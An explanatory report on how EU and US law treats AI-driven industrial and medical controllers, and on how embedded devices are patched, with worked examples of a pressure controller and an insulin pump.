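The Commission's 2022 proposal listed industrial controllers as important products, but the final list omits them. The pressure controller therefore belongs to the default class, even if its firmware contains an operating system, because an important component does not change the class of the whole product. As a result, a vendor can sell a networked controller for a chemical plant without any outside security review under this Act.

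The vendor must still ship the controller with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the technical file must include an SBOM that covers at least the main components. The vendor must then handle vulnerabilities, normally free of charge, throughout a support period that reflects how long customers expect to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. If plants typically run such controllers for fifteen years, a five-year period would be hard to justify. The Act also requires vendors to deliver security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. This is useful for learned controllers because a plant can install a patch without also receiving retrained weights.

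Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. If the vendor learns that intruders are using a flaw in its controller to hold vent valves shut, it has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and 14 days from having a fix or workaround to send a final report. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty covers even controllers sold years ago. The other duties apply only to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027 and to older ones that are substantially modified after that date.

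### Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the European Commission. It defines machinery broadly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. If a vendor builds the pressure controller into a compressor, the compressor is a machine and the regulation applies. If the vendor sells the controller as protection for a pressure vessel, the Pressure Equipment Directive governs the risk of bursting, because the Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU law covers.

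The regulation adds a security requirement called "protection against corruption". Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance with the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention. Trained weights would count as critical data if a bad set could injure someone. A related provision on control systems covers foreseeable malicious attacks and requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload.

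These provisions are narrower than the Cyber Resilience Act because they concern only attacks that affect safety. They do not cover an intruder who copies production data from the compressor without making it dangerous. Guidance is arriving late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's machinery experts approved a chapter on protection against corruption on 5 November 2026, and that the technical standard for it, prEN 50742, is still a draft. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

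### Whether frozen weights count as "self-evolving"

Most manufacturers of machinery assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need third-party assessment. One is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Machines with such a system built in also need a third party to assess that system.

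This rule does not cover a learned controller that only keeps pressure near its target, whether or not its weights are frozen. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and ordinary process control does not do this. The dispute is about networks that perform a safety function, such as recognising runaway pressure and shutting down the compressor.

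Several parts of the text suggest that a network with frozen weights is exempt. In ordinary language, such a network does not evolve. A passage of the regulation quoted by IBF Solutions deals with hazards that arise during a machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which implies change during use. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving".

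The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* takes the opposite view. Its working definition covers any software that operates on generalisations from data, even if all the training took place before use. The testing company Intertek (2025) agrees and explicitly includes reinforcement learning that the manufacturer has frozen. Both organisations sell assessments, so they have a commercial interest in this interpretation, but the recitals also support it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified outside assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems, and a frozen network can have all four. The exemption is also limited to software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", a description that fits learned weights poorly.

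Exempting frozen weights fits the wording of the rule better, but the broad interpretation fits its purpose. As of December 2026, there is no official answer. The Commission's future guide should address the point, but it will not be binding, and IBF Solutions reports that in October its editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. A vendor whose frozen network performs a shutdown would be wise to plan for a notified body. An unnecessary examination takes time and money, but if the vendor certifies the product itself and an authority later disagrees, every unit it has sold lacks a valid assessment. The vendor could also avoid the problem by having conventional software perform the shutdown and using the network only to control the pressure.

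### Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) sorts devices into four classes by risk. It puts closed-loop systems, in which the device's own measurements largely determine the treatment, in class III, the highest. The pump is therefore in class III, although the FDA put the same type of dosing software in its middle risk class.

The regulation's requirements for software are brief. The software must perform repeatably and reliably, and a single fault must not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must develop it according to the state of the art, including risk management, information security and testing. The manufacturer must also specify the minimum hardware, network and security conditions for safe use, and protect the device as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended. The regulation does not mention neural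 networks or require a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Commission's medical device coordination group has published more detailed, non-binding security guidance.

A notified body applies these general requirements to the pump. For a class III device, it audits the manufacturer's quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and reviews the clinical evidence. After certification, it audits the manufacturer at least once a year and also makes unannounced visits. The notified body is usually a private company. The manufacturer chooses and pays it, but national authorities supervise it.

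The pump's exclusion from the Cyber Resilience Act leads to oddly different reporting rules for similar flaws. If intruders exploit a flaw in the pressure controller, its vendor must send a warning within 24 hours. If they exploit a similar flaw in the pump, the manufacturer must report it as a serious incident if it harmed a patient or might have done so. The usual limit for that report is 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and serious threats to public health.

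### High-risk safety components under the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. A learned controller is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and a law listed in the Act's Annex I both covers that product and requires a third party to assess it.

A component can be a safety component because its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most learned controllers that could hurt someone will therefore remain safety components, however they are marketed.

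The pump's network clearly meets both conditions. A wrong dose can kill, so the network affects safety even if its maker describes it as a convenience that spares the wearer from calculating doses. A notified body also has to assess every class III device.

The pressure controller is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, which is a safety component because of its purpose. The invented controller only regulates pressure, so its status depends on what happens when it fails. Under the guidelines, which the Commission drafted before the July amendment, AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon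 monoxide. By that reasoning, the vendor could argue that a spring-loaded relief valve makes the controller's failures harmless. This is a good argument if the valve is large enough for the worst case and releases the gas somewhere safe, but it fails if the valve vents toxic vapour near workers.

Under the Pressure Equipment Directive, manufacturers themselves assess equipment in the lowest of four risk categories, so a controller on a small, low-pressure vessel would not be high-risk. The same controller would fall under a separate list of high-risk uses if it were a safety component in a city's gas supply.

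The manufacturer of a high-risk system must show that it manages risks throughout the system's life and that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the pump's training data came mostly from adults, for example, the manufacturer could not easily justify selling it for children. The system must log events automatically, and its instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations. People must be able to oversee the system and intervene. For a pump that doses a sleeping wearer, this probably means alarms, a stop button and a safe fallback. The system must also withstand errors and attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs.

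The notified body checks these points together with the medical ones. It can demand access to the training data and order more tests. If other reasonable checks fail, it can also inspect the trained model, including all 1,889 weights. The Act does not specify how accurate a dosing network has to be, so the notified body must judge this from standards and clinical evidence.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

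The European Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It delayed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Rules for the separate list of high-risk uses, which includes gas and electricity supply, now start on 2 December 2027. The stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready.

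A manufacturer that sells the first pump of a given model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. An update that retrains the network may count as such a change.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* changes the rules most for machinery. It removes machines from the direct reach of the high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The German occupational safety body KAN notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that legislators introduced this amendment at short notice and that it long remained contentious. Pressure equipment remains directly under the high-risk rules. The same network could therefore be subject to AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation when it runs a compressor and directly through the AI Act when it protects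 a pressure vessel.

The dispute over whether frozen weights count as self-evolving also affects the new machinery requirements. These requirements will cover only high-risk AI systems, and in machinery that status depends on whether the product belongs to a category for which the regulation prescribes stricter assessment. If frozen weights are not self-evolving, many learned safety functions would not be subject to notified-body assessment or the AI requirements of 2028.

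Medical devices also stayed under the AI Act, with what Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) calls a more limited mechanism. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because another product law already gives equal or better protection. The pump's manufacturer might then be able to document its risk management once, but it cannot yet know which duties will be limited. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to the same position as machinery.

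The amendments also deal with a shortage of qualified assessors. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or pressure equipment may assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. Each designation will specify product types and technologies, with separate codes for AI that processes signals and AI that learns from its environment.

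The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them. This applies to the pressure controller but not to the pump, which falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. A vendor can use it to organise much of the evidence that the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation both call for, although neither law requires its use. Separate parts apply to plant operators, the companies that assemble control systems, and component suppliers. Designers divide a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identify the connections between them.

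The standard has four security levels, based on the kind of attacker that the protection should withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaches security casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | An attacker like that in level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

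Security levels apply separately to seven groups of requirements, including authentication, system integrity and availability. For example, the zone around the vent valve might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality. If the pressure controller can provide only level 2 for integrity, the designers can still use it with a compensating control, such as a firewall that accepts commands from only one operator station. These security levels are unrelated to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, which concern how rarely a safety function may fail.

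To certify a component, an assessor checks the supplier's development process against part 4-1 of the standard and the component's security functions against part 4-2. An embedded device at level 1 must support updates, and at level 2 and above it must also verify that each update is authentic. ISASecure, the private scheme that NIST lists, certifies components against both parts.

A controller with badly trained weights could pass all of these checks if its file was authentic and unaltered, because they do not test whether the network opens the valve at the right moment. The levels are also based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. The findings of Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics on AI-assisted attacks weaken that assumption. A plant operator that chose level 2 a few years ago because it expected only unskilled attackers should probably reconsider.

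### Industrial controllers in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act or the Machinery Regulation, so no agency requires the pressure controller's vendor to submit evidence about the controller's security or trained weights. A controller with a radio transmitter needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission, but that authorisation concerns radio emissions.

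US federal safety law puts most of the responsibility on the employer that uses the equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has a process safety rule for sites that hold large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. Under this rule, the employer must analyse the hazards, document that its equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, and keep controls and emergency shutdown systems in working order. It must also review any change before making it, except when replacing a part with an equivalent one. Replacing a PID controller with a neural network would need such a review, but the rule does not specify what evidence about the network would be enough.

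OSHA also requires most electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a private laboratory it recognises, such as UL. This is the nearest thing to compulsory certification for an ordinary industrial controller, but the tests mainly address fire and electric shock. Some sectors have extra rules. Large electricity companies, for example, must manage security risks from their suppliers, but that duty again falls on the buyer.

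Buyers have to obtain everything else by contract. A chemical company can refuse to buy a controller without an IEC 62443 certificate, an SBOM and a promise of ten years of patches. This has an advantage, because the plant's engineers know the relief valve's size and where it vents, while an assessor of the controller alone does not. But it works poorly for small plants, which have little bargaining power and are unlikely to employ anyone who can evaluate a trained network. Even if all its customers are small, a European vendor must at least produce a technical file that authorities can demand to see.

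### Several laws for one product

During the negotiations over the Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to remove all regulated products from the AI Act's direct scope. It argued that these industries were already heavily regulated and that another layer would add duplication and cost (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). This is a serious concern in machinery, where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized. The compressor's maker must follow two regulations with different reporting duties and starting dates, and a third set of requirements will follow in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly provided more time without fixing this.

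The main argument for having several laws is that they cover different risks. An assessor of pressure equipment knows about steel and welds, but may never have considered whether training data were representative. The European Parliament and Council of the EU maintain that the AI Act addresses AI-specific risks, such as unpredictable model behaviour, without duplicating product law. General laws also fill gaps. If the relief valve keeps the pressure controller from being a safety component, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to the controller, but the Cyber Resilience Act still requires its vendor to patch it. Manufacturers can also combine much of the paperwork by covering AI risks in their existing risk and quality management systems and signing one declaration of conformity for all the laws.

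The case for separate laws is stronger on substance than the case against them, but manufacturers have good reason to complain that the laws fit together poorly. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as something sold separately that the machine can run without, while the AI Act's definition can include the controller that makes the machine work. This mismatch remains even though machinery is no longer directly subject to the AI Act, because the new machinery requirements will still use the AI Act's definition to decide which systems they cover.

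## How embedded devices are patched and why patches come late

US law already requires the pump's manufacturer to make security patches available, and the Cyber Resilience Act will soon require the same of the pressure controller's vendor. But a patch doesn't protect anyone until it is installed, which often takes months with embedded systems. Some of the delay is due to neglect. Much of the rest is spent on engineers checking that the patch won't hurt anyone, or on waiting for a chance to install it.

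### From a reported flaw to a patched pump

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the example pump's Bluetooth software. An overlong message overflows the memory set aside for it, and an attacker within radio range can use this to run commands on the pump. The manufacturer bought this software from a supplier that also sells to dozens of other device makers.

When a supplier's software has a flaw, the device manufacturer has to find out which of its products contain the flawed version. An accurate software bill of materials (SBOM) makes this quick if the supplier tells its customers about the flaw. The *Project Memoria lookback report*, by the security company Forescout, describes suppliers that silently fixed flaws in embedded networking software. Millions of devices stayed vulnerable for a long time without their makers knowing. Even when a supplier announces a fix, each device maker has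 to build it into its own firmware, and Forescout's *How Embedded TCPIP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities* warns that some firmware may never receive it.

The fix may be a single line of code that checks the length of a message. Engineers then do regression testing, repeating earlier tests to see whether the change has broken anything else. For the pump, they would test pairing, alarms and meal requests, and leave some pumps running for days to look for faults that take time to appear. They would also feed thousands of stored glucose histories to the dosing network and compare the doses with those from before the patch, since a Bluetooth fix should not change any of them. A difference in even the last decimal place of one dose would mean the patch had affected something it was not supposed to touch.

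Next, the manufacturer signs the finished firmware. It uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file, and every pump holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. The FDA recommends that the signature also cover the version number. The update server sends the signed file to the wearer's phone, and the app passes it to the pump by radio. The phone does not have to be trustworthy, because the pump would reject an altered update, though a malicious app on the phone could still hold the update back. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven, who worked on phone-based diabetes care in 2008, says he would no longer treat the phone as a trusted device (Zorz, 2026, *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*).

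The pump stores the new firmware in a spare slot in its memory while the old firmware keeps dosing. If the phone goes out of range during the transfer, the old firmware stays intact and the transfer can resume later. Once the file is complete, the pump checks the signature and version number, waits until it has delivered a five-minute dose, and restarts.

A small program called the bootloader runs first and starts the new firmware on trial. The new firmware has perhaps 30 seconds to confirm that it can read the sensor, reach the motor and load all 1,889 weights correctly. If it does not report success in time, a hardware timer restarts the pump and the bootloader goes back to the firmware in the old slot. The wearer might not notice anything. This fallback only catches firmware that fails to start properly, so firmware that starts normally and then gives slightly too much insulin would pass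 the trial.

### Rollback protection

The old firmware still has a valid signature after the update. An attacker who kept a copy could send it to the pump, which would verify the signature and install the file, bringing back the Bluetooth flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in memory that can only count upward, so the pump rejects any firmware below that number.

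The pump should raise this minimum only after the new firmware has passed its trial. If it raised the minimum earlier and the new firmware failed to start, the pump would reject its backup copy and have nothing to run.

Rollback protection makes it harder to restore an old version when the new one turns out to be worse. Suppose version 8 fixes the Bluetooth flaw, but a week later wearers report low glucose at night. The engineers want to return to version 7 because it dosed safely, but the pumps will no longer install it, and attackers may know how to exploit its Bluetooth flaw. The FDA recommends blocking downgrades "unless absolutely necessary for safety reasons" and logging any that happen. It suggests signing new metadata for each authorised downgrade as one possible method. The manufacturer would have to limit that permission, for example by having it expire after a few days, so that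 an attacker couldn't save it and use it later.

It is usually better to release a version 9 that combines the dosing code of version 7 with the Bluetooth fix, but the engineers have to build and test it while wearers are still having lows. Manufacturers of learned controllers can prepare for part of this problem by keeping the weights in a separate signed file with its own version number. If retrained weights caused the lows, the pump could then return to the old weights and keep the new Bluetooth software. The manufacturer would need to have tested the old weights with the new firmware beforehand, which is a fairly small job.

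### Causes of delay

Keeping a spare slot for a second copy of the firmware doubles the memory it needs. If the pump had 512 kilobytes for firmware and the firmware took up 300, two copies would not fit. The pump would have to overwrite its only copy, and if the battery failed halfway, the wearer would have no insulin until someone repaired the pump. A manufacturer in that position would probably save updates for serious flaws. The FDA advises designers to allow extra storage and processing power for future patches, since nobody can add memory to a pump after it is sold. The learned controller's weights take up less than 8 kilobytes, so they contribute little to the shortage.

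The pump can restart between doses to install a patch, but the pressure controller runs continuously. It acts ten times a second, so a 30-second restart would miss 300 cycles. Operators would have to control the valve by hand during the restart or delay the patch until a planned shutdown, which might be a year away. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) concludes that the usual advice to patch early and often is rarely feasible in industrial plants, because each change requires planning, downtime and rigorous testing.

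Researchers have found ways to patch controllers while they run. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a tool that alters a control program in memory during the idle time between cycles, and its developers tried it on a real controller connected to a simulated desalination plant. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) presents a method for devices with different types of processor. These techniques avoid the restart, but the patches still need testing, and a plant manager may be reluctant to let anyone change a program while it is controlling pressure.

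A security patch can change a learned controller's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The pump's radio and dosing network share a processor, so a slower Bluetooth routine might delay a dose calculation. An operating system update might bring a new maths library that rounds numbers differently. The differences would be tiny, but each dose affects the next glucose reading, so the engineers can't assume they will stay tiny. They may have to revalidate the controller by repeating the simulator runs and bench tests, and some changes also need regulatory review. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) points out that an incorrect patch could itself harm patients. If the designers had put the radio on a separate chip, most Bluetooth patches would need much less retesting.

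**Missing suppliers and tools.** If the Bluetooth supplier has gone out of business, the manufacturer may have only the compiled program, which is hard to edit safely, and then has to replace the whole component. Even with the source code, engineers need the original compiler. If they can find only a newer version, rebuilding the firmware for a one-line fix may change all of it slightly, and they then have to repeat every test. The FDA therefore recommends preserving the complete set of build tools, test suites and emulators, and planning for suppliers that disappear. For the pump, this should include the software that converts the trained weights into the format the pump uses.

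Most hospital administrators do not let their devices connect directly to the internet to fetch patches, according to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)*. A technician may then have to visit each device, and patients with implants may need to go to a clinic. The pump avoids these visits by updating through the wearer's phone, but the wearer still has to accept the update, which manufacturers can encourage more easily than they can force.

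### Measured patch times

No public source seems to report patch times for insulin pumps or process controllers as a group. The FDA asks manufacturers for their average patch times but does not appear to publish them. The available measurements come from other kinds of software.

*Talos* (2017) found that patches for general software came out an average of about a month and a half after a flaw was disclosed, and that a third of flaws took more than 30 days to patch. Patches for embedded operating systems take longer. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* reports that the widely used FreeRTOS and Zephyr typically need three to six months to complete an upgrade, and that TizenRT may take more than a year to patch known flaws.

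Phones should be easier to patch than pumps because they have plenty of memory, a wealthy manufacturer and an owner who can restart them safely. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked flaws in Linux, the system underneath Android, that the researchers had exploited. On Google's Pixel phones, eight combinations of flaw and phone model had received a patch, with a median delay of 149.5 days from disclosure and a maximum of 262. Another nine were still unpatched after a median of at least 94 days. The sample is very small, but pumps seem unlikely to do much better.

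The slowest patch on record may be for a network camera. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) found that the camera maker Axis took up to 6,017 days, or about 16 and a half years, to patch a flaw in one of its models. That figure is a maximum and is little evidence of how quickly Axis usually patches flaws.

### Exposure in device-days

A manufacturer can estimate the cost of delay by multiplying the number of devices by the time each stays vulnerable. With illustrative figures, suppose there are 10,000 pumps, the patch comes out 60 days after disclosure, and wearers take an average of 90 more days to install it. Then

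$$E = N\,(T_{\text{release}} + \bar{T}_{\text{install}}) = 10{,}000 \times (60 + 90) = 1{,}500{,}000 \text{ device-days}$$

If the manufacturer spends 30 more days retesting the learned controller before release, exposure rises by 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 device-days, or 20%, to a total of 1.8 million. The retesting may still be worthwhile, because a bad patch could affect all 10,000 wearers within weeks, whereas an attacker has to come within radio range of each pump. But 30 days would be hard to justify for a patch that provably leaves the dosing code and its timing unchanged.

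A manufacturer can save time by testing less before release and sending the patch to 100 volunteers first. If the other 9,900 wearers wait a week, exposure rises by only 69,300 device-days. But small trials miss rare faults. A fault that affects one pump in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of the volunteers' pumps.

The average also hides people who never update. Suppose 500 wearers ignore the patch and use their pumps for 1,200 days after disclosure, while the other 9,500 match the original average. The total becomes

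$$9{,}500 \times 150 + 500 \times 1{,}200 = 2{,}025{,}000$$

These 500 people add more exposure than the extra month of retesting does, so the manufacturer might reduce exposure more by phoning them than by rushing its engineers.

Device-days measure risk only indirectly, because some days are more dangerous than others. For example, attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them* reports a 2026 attack on a decoy set up by Forescout, a Lantronix converter of the kind that connects older equipment to a network. The attack came after Lantronix had patched the flaw but two weeks before Forescout published any details, and Forescout thinks the attackers may have worked out the flaw from the patch. If so, the 90 days after release could be more dangerous than the 60 days before it, and slow installation matters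 more than a count of device-days would indicate.

### The 2017 Abbott pacemaker update

A 2017 pacemaker update shows how hard it can be to decide whether to install a patch. A security research firm and an investment fund that was betting against the company's shares had publicised flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later owned. An attacker with commercially available equipment could have drained a pacemaker's battery or changed how it paced the heart. FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) announced new firmware for 465,000 pacemakers implanted in US patients. With the update, any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker had to provide authorisation. *Adoption of Blockchain in Health Care* reports that another 280,000 pacemakers outside the United States were affected.

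Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute, and afterwards it returned to its earlier settings. The FDA published the rates at which St. Jude's previous firmware updates had gone wrong. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 US pacemakers:

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected number in 465,000 |
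|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | – |

The most common failure was fairly harmless because the pacemaker went back to its old firmware. But updating every pacemaker could have been expected to disable about 14 of them, and nobody knew of any patient harmed by an attacker through the flaws. The FDA advised doctors to discuss whether to update at each patient's next regular visit, and to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, the age of the device and the patient's wishes. For patients who could not manage without pacing, it suggested doing the update where staff could quickly provide temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker. It advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

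Many doctors and patients seem to have declined or postponed the update. Saxon reports in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that about 25% of patients who had visited a clinic since the announcement had received the update. A patch for the home units that communicate with the implants was sent remotely and reached more than 80% of actively monitored patients within two months. The two patches carried different risks, so the comparison is imperfect, but requiring a visit and a decision clearly reduced uptake.

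Saxon, who chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, also reports that the update had not left any pacemaker permanently inoperable. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the FDA's warning was excessive, because even 100,000 updates would be expected to cause only about three such failures at the earlier rate.

The pump's manufacturer should publish failure rates for its updates like those available for the pacemaker update. Doctors needed those rates to weigh the risk of updating the pacemaker against the risk of an attack, although nobody could put a number on the chance of an attack.

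### Forescout's AI-assisted search for flaws

In November 2026, Forescout reported an experiment that tested what flaws publicly available AI models could find in ten TCP/IP stacks on a small budget. These stacks are the software that lets devices communicate over networks, and both industrial and medical equipment use them. The researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown, and rated 52% of the new ones high or critical in severity.

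Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* describes how a team used AI to look for flaws in discontinued devices. Ordinary code scanners first searched for suspicious patterns using 32 rules based on the team's earlier investigations. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspicious code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, with guidance from researchers. It produced 362 initial findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. About two thirds of these were rejected during testing and review.

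The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports Forescout's estimate that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. This comparison leaves out the time spent building the system and writing its rules. The team had also already studied seven of the ten stacks, so a newcomer would have needed longer. The models cost about $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or roughly $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* gives $2.58 per finding, but that figure covers only automated code inspection and counts all 362 initial findings.

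The system found only 33 (40%) of the 82 known flaws that the team used for comparison. It was best at finding memory errors like the one in the pump's Bluetooth software and worse at finding mistakes in logic or design, such as supposedly random numbers that an attacker could predict. A manufacturer that ran this system on its firmware and found nothing would therefore have weak evidence that the firmware was secure. The misses matter much less to an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works. Compiled software without source code cost about six times as much to inspect and took about twice as long.

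Patching devices still takes months, even though finding flaws now takes days. Sixty-six new flaws in ten stacks is an average of almost seven per stack. If the pump's manufacturer fixed seven flaws one at a time and retested for 30 days after each fix, the tests alone would take seven months. It could combine the fixes into one release, but then the first flaw it learned of would stay unpatched until the last fix was ready. A six-month routine cycle looks too slow for serious flaws, even if it was reasonable a few years ago. The more practical response is to make retesting faster by automating the comparison of old and new doses and by separating the dosing code from the radio.

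Forescout sells security products and benefits from alarm about such flaws, but practical results support its claims. The team reported 54 of the new flaws to developers, several projects have issued fixes, and Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three product lines.

The large number of vulnerability reports may also slow the early steps of patching. In ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*, Forescout's head of research, Daniel dos Santos, says it can take about three months for a vendor to confirm a flaw and for the flaw to receive an official identifier. Vendors also have to sort through AI-generated reports of flaws that do not exist. AI could speed up this sorting and help write fixes, but plants that install patches only during an annual shutdown would still have to wait for it.

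### End of support

Some of the flaws Forescout found will never have an official patch because the maker of the affected device has gone out of business. The researchers examined firmware from the device, a discontinued wireless access point, and found seven flaws specific to it, including an administrator password that nobody could change and a memory error in the process for uploading new firmware.

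More often the vendor still exists but has stopped supporting the product. The pressure controller may run for fifteen years on an operating system whose supplier maintains each version for five. Any flaw found after year five may stay unless the vendor moves the controller to a newer version, which would require extensive retesting. The problem is easy to overlook because a device works the same after support ends. The pump would give the same doses from the same 1,889 weights, and the wearer would see no sign of danger.

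If devices remain in use after support ends, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer have an agreed process for transferring the risk to the user and warn the user that this risk will probably grow. Transferring the risk makes some sense when the user is a hospital with a security team, but little sense when the user is someone who wears a pump at home and can do nothing about a memory error. Manufacturers of home devices should preferably offer a replacement before support ends.

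Unsupported devices are common, although the best recent figures come from vendors. TechTarget reports that nearly 30% of buyers in RunSafe's survey were using devices past the end of support, and that 44%, presumably of that group, were running such devices with known, unpatched flaws. Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026) reports Forescout data that put legacy versions of Windows at 35% in healthcare, a share that rose after support for Windows 10 ended.

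Buyers have the most influence before they sign a contract. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Forescout advises buyers to make suppliers state how long they will support a product. An assessor can also ask for this support period and compare it with how long people are likely to use the device.

### Compensating controls

When a patch is late or will never come, the remaining option is to protect the device from outside with compensating controls.

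| Control | What it protects against | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network zone behind a firewall | Intruders on the internet or the office network | A technician connects an infected laptop inside the zone |
| Gateway that blocks known attack messages | Attacks on one specific flaw | The attacker changes the message, or encryption hides it |
| Switching off a service or radio | Any attack that needs it | Users lose the function |
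| Monitoring for unusual traffic | Intrusions that would go unnoticed | The alarm may come after the damage |
| Relief valve or other physical protection | One dangerous outcome, whatever its cause | It does not prevent other harm, such as lost production |

Dividing the network into zones is the most important alternative to patching for industrial equipment. Huff and colleagues studied CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog and estimated that 65% of the entries could affect software in industrial plants. Of those, 74% needed no action by a user, so training staff not to click on suspicious links would not have stopped attackers from exploiting them. Only 13% of all the entries came with specific advice from the vendor on what to do instead of patching.

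The researchers then used public descriptions of the attacks to work out 252 alternative measures of their own for 198 flaws. The most common was separating networks. They rated the measures by expected effectiveness but did not test them in working plants, so the result is better evidence that alternatives exist than that they work. Still, a plant could apply most of them without changing the control program, and so would not have to retest the learned controller.

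This approach suits the pressure controller, which stays in one place on a network that the plant owns. It does much less for the pump, because a firewall cannot protect a wearer in public from a nearby attacker. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that 42% of the attacks it examined could be carried out remotely and 92% were simple to perform, and it calls measures such as separate networks essential. But it also gives an insulin pump, the MiniMed 508, as an example of a device that people wear outside any protected hospital network.

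The wearer could switch off the radio. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that in 2018 Abbott offered this option for some implanted defibrillators that could not accept a firmware update. In the invented pump, however, the glucose sensor also sends its readings by radio. With the radio off, the network would have no input and the pump would have to fall back to a fixed background dose. The wearer would also have to switch the radio on again to receive the patch.

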